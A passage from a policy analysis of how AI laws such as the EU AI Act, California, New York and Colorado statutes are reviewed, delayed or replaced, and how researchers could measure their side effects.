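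Researchers also wanted the results of the companies' own experiments, in which randomly chosen users get a different version of a product. These results would be especially valuable for detecting side effects. If a company tries a new safety filter on a random half of its users, the other half show what would have happened without it, so researchers don't have to construct an artificial comparison group.

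The right will soon apply to one AI company, OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI's duties under the DSA begin in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that it is unsettled how far these duties cover conversations that involve no search, although one can argue that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. A researcher who suspects that ChatGPT refuses too many harmless questions might present this as a risk to free expression, which the DSA covers. The AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right.

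A law that specified the required figures in advance, such as weekly refusals and hours of use, would avoid much of the argument over what counts as data. It could also require reporting to start early enough to provide a baseline.

### Measuring without the company's consent

Outsiders can learn a good deal as ordinary customers. The engineers who drove Volkswagen's cars on the road did not need the company's permission, and neither did the students who searched employers' websites for bias audits. To study displacement, researchers could try to buy a restricted AI service from suppliers the rule doesn't cover and record which checks each supplier makes. To study hiring software, they could send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Different responses can reveal unequal treatment, though not whether the software or a person caused it.

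Test purchases and repeated queries only reveal what a customer can see, so they can't show that a developer decided not to run a safety test. Researchers have to ask people who work or used to work for the developer about such decisions.

Such surveys need careful questions. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and not detailed enough. METR's earlier research had also found that people's confidence in their answers to such questions doesn't match how often they are right. A survey that asked safety researchers how much a law had slowed them down would have the same problem. It would be better to ask how many planned studies they had dropped in the past year and why, and to ask this once before the law takes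 effect as well.

Volunteers can also pool their experiences. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker* invites researchers to record whether platforms granted, rejected or had yet to decide their requests, so it doesn't depend on the platforms' own figures. But rejected applicants may be more likely to take part. If a platform rejects 50 of 100 requests, and 40 percent of the rejected applicants respond but only 20 percent of the successful ones do, the tracker will show 20 rejections and 10 approvals, a rejection rate of 67 percent instead of the actual 50 percent.

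Comparisons between companies can still be valid despite this bias. Suppose that the rejection rates of 75 percent for X and 25 percent for TikTok came entirely from such volunteers, and that rejected applicants were twice as likely as accepted ones to respond for both companies. The true rates would then be about 60 percent for X and 14 percent for TikTok, and X would still be far more restrictive.

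## Who reviews an AI rule, and what makes it change

Suppose a university that tests chatbots every week finds that a new law has made them refuse more harmless requests. It can publish the result, but only a legislature or a regulator can change the law, and neither may look at the evidence unless something obliges it to. Governments have five common ways of arranging this:

| Arrangement | Who acts, and when | Usual evidence | If nobody acts |
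|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Usually the body that runs the rule, by a set date | Consultations, regulators' reports, incident data | The rule stays |
| Expiry date | The legislature, before the date | Whatever supporters and opponents collect | The rule ends |
| Staged start | The legislature or regulator, before each stage | Experience with earlier stages | The next stage begins |
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervising authority, with companies that volunteer | Supervised trials of real products | The rule stays |
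| Independent audit | An audit office, by its own choice or at the legislature's request | The regulator's files, interviews, the office's own tests | The rule stays, and so does the way the regulator enforces it |

An expiry date puts the most pressure on a legislature, but it can end a rule before anyone knows what the rule did. The US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years and let the ban lapse in September 2004. That year Christopher Koper, who had evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, judged it too early to say how the ban had affected gun crime. The ban exempted millions of weapons and magazines from before 1994, so any effect would have come slowly.

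A sandbox can show early on that a requirement is unclear or needlessly expensive. It is much less likely to show that an activity has moved elsewhere, because companies that avoid the rule don't apply to join. Participants also know that the authority is watching them. If more companies applied than the authority could supervise, it could choose participants by lottery and use the other applicants as a comparison group.

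Independent audits matter because a regulator that reviews its own rule is judging its own work. In New York City, state auditors found far more potential problems in employers' bias audits than the department that enforces the AI hiring law had. But the auditors could only make recommendations, and the department did not accept all of them.

### What the AI laws oblige someone to review

The EU's AI Act gives most of the work to the European Commission, which proposed the Act and enforces part of it through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out these main duties:

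| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether to add high-risk areas, extend the transparency duties or strengthen supervision |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement |
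| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the first years |

Only one item comes close to a search for side effects. The 2028 report must consider how many companies enter the market after the Act starts to apply, and how many of them are small or medium-sized. This could help show whether compliance costs favour large companies, but the Article doesn't require figures on how many entered before or how many left. Without the earlier figures, readers couldn't tell whether 300 new companies in a year was a rise or a fall. Someone would have to reconstruct the baseline from company registers.

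The 2029 evaluation can cover any side effect, but the Commission is not required to look for any. It must take into account the findings of "other relevant bodies or sources", so outside researchers can put their evidence forward.

The Act also contains a weak expiry date. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses on its own, but only for five years from August 2024. This power then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. This puts much less pressure on legislators than an ordinary expiry date, because the power continues if they do nothing.

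California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Those definitions contain the law's compute and revenue thresholds. The recommendations go to the legislature (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), so the department can't move a threshold itself. If the legislature did move one, researchers would have a good test for bunching.

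New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to report every year on large developers. Illinois will require yearly audits of each large developer. These duties concern the companies or the laws' coverage, and none requires anyone to ask what else the laws have changed.

### The EU's first yearly review

The Commission adopted the first of its yearly assessments on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes three sources of evidence:

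1. Member states answered questions at meetings and in writing. Most saw no need to change either list and thought it too early to judge.
2. A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10 percent proposed further bans, and around 20 percent proposed changes such as additional high-risk uses.
3. The Commission went through 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had collected from January 2024 to May 2025. It picked out around 30 percent for closer study, or roughly 1,100.

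The consultation figures may overstate how satisfied people were, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped a question as content with the list. For example, if 300 of the 547 respondents skipped the question on high-risk uses, the 20 percent who wanted changes would be about 44 percent of those who answered.

The review searched for dangers that the Act had missed, and its method was very unlikely to find side effects. Databases of AI incidents rarely include a hiring tool that a company never launches or a harmless question that a chatbot refuses. The legal tests for changing the high-risk list have the same limit, because neither requires the Commission to check whether the rule has pushed people towards something worse. To add a use, the Commission must show that it is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high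 risk and that removing it would not reduce protection.

The review did identify one potential gap in the Act's bans, which did not cover AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The EU has since banned such systems, effective 2 December 2026. The review probably didn't prompt the ban, because EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the amending law in the same month that the Commission adopted its report. Still, the ban shows that the EU can amend the Act quickly when a harm is obvious and few people defend it. A rule's side effects are usually less obvious, and the people they hurt may not know that the rule is the cause.

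American regulators have a longer record of reviewing their rules. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that the agencies it examined had completed more than 1,300 reviews since 2001. Required reviews mostly led to no change, while voluntary ones led to action more often. In 2014 the office found that over 90 percent of the analyses agencies had completed under a recent presidential initiative led them to revise, clarify or remove part of a rule. The agencies had largely chosen those rules themselves, probably because they already suspected a problem, so the figure can't be applied to rules in general. It does suggest that a review achieves more when the reviewer already suspects a specific problem.

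### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's strictest duties, for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more expensive than expected. Standards matter because a company that follows them can presume it meets the law's requirements. Without them, it has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "human oversight" requires.

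The evidence for the delay was partly observed and partly predicted. Most of it comes from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), and the estimated savings come from Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service:

| Evidence | Observed or predicted? |
|---|---|
| The European standards bodies missed their deadline of 31 August 2025 | Observed |
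| Many member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming authorities | Observed |
| Without standards, a fifth of companies in a survey expected costs at least 80 percent higher | Predicted |
| The delay would save businesses €68 million to €204 million | Predicted |

The Commission acknowledged that it had no reliable calculations of compliance costs because most of the Act did not yet apply. The survey drew only 44 responses, and the published percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered the question about missing standards. One fifth of those companies, meaning either three or six, expected costs to rise by 80 percent or more.

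The evidence was somewhat better for another change in the same law. From February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. In the survey, 54 percent of respondents said this duty had added to their costs, even though they had already been training staff. Companies said they had actually paid these costs, but they reported them from memory and had an interest in a lighter rule. The EU weakened the duty, so companies now have to support their employees' learning but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

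Critics objected to how the EU reached its decision as well as to the delay itself. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* describes the evidence as weak and the timetable as rushed. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* points out that the Commission couldn't consult the Advisory Forum the Act provides for, because nobody had set it up. A critic quoted in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) warned that someone could be denied a loan because of a biased model and never know it. Nobody seems to have estimated how many such cases the duties would have prevented during the delay.

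The missed deadlines were a good reason to postpone the duties, since companies would otherwise have faced fines under rules that nobody could yet explain or check. They gave less support for any particular length of delay. The Commission first proposed starting the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other aids were ready, with a final date in case they never were. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, wanted the start date tied to readiness in this way, while CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, preferred fixed dates. The EU adopted fixed dates, which make planning easier, but if the standards are late again, it will have to choose in 2027 between postponing the duties again and enforcing them without the standards.

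### What the delay does to the evidence

The postponement did not move the review dates. By the Commission's 2028 report, the duties for uses such as hiring will have applied for eight months instead of the two years originally planned, and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices will begin on the day the report is due. The incident data in the Commission's first yearly review were almost a year old when it appeared. If later reviews use data of the same age, the 2028 report will have none from after the high-risk duties began, and the 2029 evaluation will have about eight months of data on hiring software. By comparison, Lu and colleagues had six years of data from after the antidepressant warnings, and researchers still disagree about what those warnings did.

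The staged start may also discourage companies from redesigning their products. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the rules start to apply to it stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release hiring software in November 2027 and avoid redesigning it afterwards, even if a redesign would make it fairer. The longer the EU waits to apply the rules, the more products qualify for the exemption. As with the American weapons ban, the exemption would also delay the law's effects and make them harder to see.

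Researchers could detect this by checking whether releases of new hiring tools bunch just before 2 December 2027 and become rare just after it, and whether exempt tools receive fewer major updates than comparable tools outside the EU. Release dates and version histories are often public, so outsiders could start collecting them now.

### Colorado replaces a law that never started

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had an even shorter life, because the state repealed it before it took effect:

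| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the law with reservations and asks legislators to revisit it before it starts in February 2026 |
| 2025 | Legislators can't agree on a revision and only move the start to June 2026 |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs a narrower replacement, 47 days before the old law would have started |
| 1 January 2027 | The replacement is due to start |

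Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes how a working group that included legislators, the governor's office and the attorney general's office broke the deadlock over the state's AI law. The replacement law requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could still delay the new law.

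The main side effect people feared was that technology companies would avoid Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the industry had expressed this concern. It was a prediction, and because the law never came into force, researchers could not measure its effects in operation. They could have looked for companies that left or cancelled products in anticipation, but the published accounts of the repeal cite no such study. Those accounts mention costs, fears of overregulation and federal pressure. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) counts the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws among the signs of the wider concern.

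This doesn't make the repeal a mistake. Colorado had also adopted the law based on predictions, about how much discrimination it would prevent, and a legislature that doubts its own forecast needn't wait for companies to leave. The replacement also had broad support from both parties. But the repeal didn't settle whether the old law would have protected people at little cost, as supporters believed, or driven companies away, as opponents believed.

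The replacement law gives researchers another chance to find out, by comparing the number of AI products and new technology companies in Colorado with those in similar states. The best baseline is from before May 2024, because companies have known since then that some law was coming. Researchers should also watch the law's phrase "materially influence". Depending on how Colorado's attorney general and courts read it, companies might be able to escape the law by giving a tool's score a little less weight, as employers can in New York City.

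### Rules built to learn

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, February 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich argue that AI rules should be open to revision. When steam trains were new, they write, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the real danger, exploding boilers. AI regulators may be making a similar mistake. Waiting until everyone understands the technology would not solve this, because doing nothing also shapes how it develops. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser therefore recommend that legislators act now, collect evidence throughout a rule's life and expect to change it.

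In 1980, the technology scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that Carvão and colleagues apply to AI. Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time it knows, changing course is difficult. A rule that the legislature can easily revise makes early action less risky.

One objection is that companies can't plan around a rule that may soon change. When the Commission asked for evidence on its digital reforms, respondents of every kind, including businesses, opposed a major overhaul of the AI Act because they wanted legal certainty. The Jacques Delors Centre warned that several of the changes could create new uncertainty and loopholes. Companies that expect another postponement may also put off preparing, and their lack of preparation then becomes a reason to postpone the rule.

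Frequent revision also gives lobbyists more opportunities. CCIA used the debate over delaying the high-risk duties to ask for a higher compute threshold for general-purpose models, which fall under a separate part of the Act. Large companies can take part in every round, while a charity with two policy staff may manage only one. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note in their essay that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability, but they don't explain how to keep a learning process from becoming a permanent negotiation.

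The EU and Colorado both recently changed their rules before seeing how they worked, which fits the objection that revision can come before the evidence. They therefore learned about preparation and politics. Governments can also act fast without a review clause, as the US government did when it lifted its June 2026 order against Anthropic within three weeks. But they lack a way to wait for evidence and then use it.

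A legislature could deal separately with the two reasons for changing a rule. If standards or authorities aren't ready, it can postpone the rule's start date without reopening its content. To judge the effects, it could name a few suspected side effects in the law, set the size of change that would trigger an early review, and otherwise leave the content alone until the main review. It could also schedule the main review for a fixed time after the duties begin. If Article 112 had done this, postponing the high-risk duties by 16 months would have postponed their review by the same amount.
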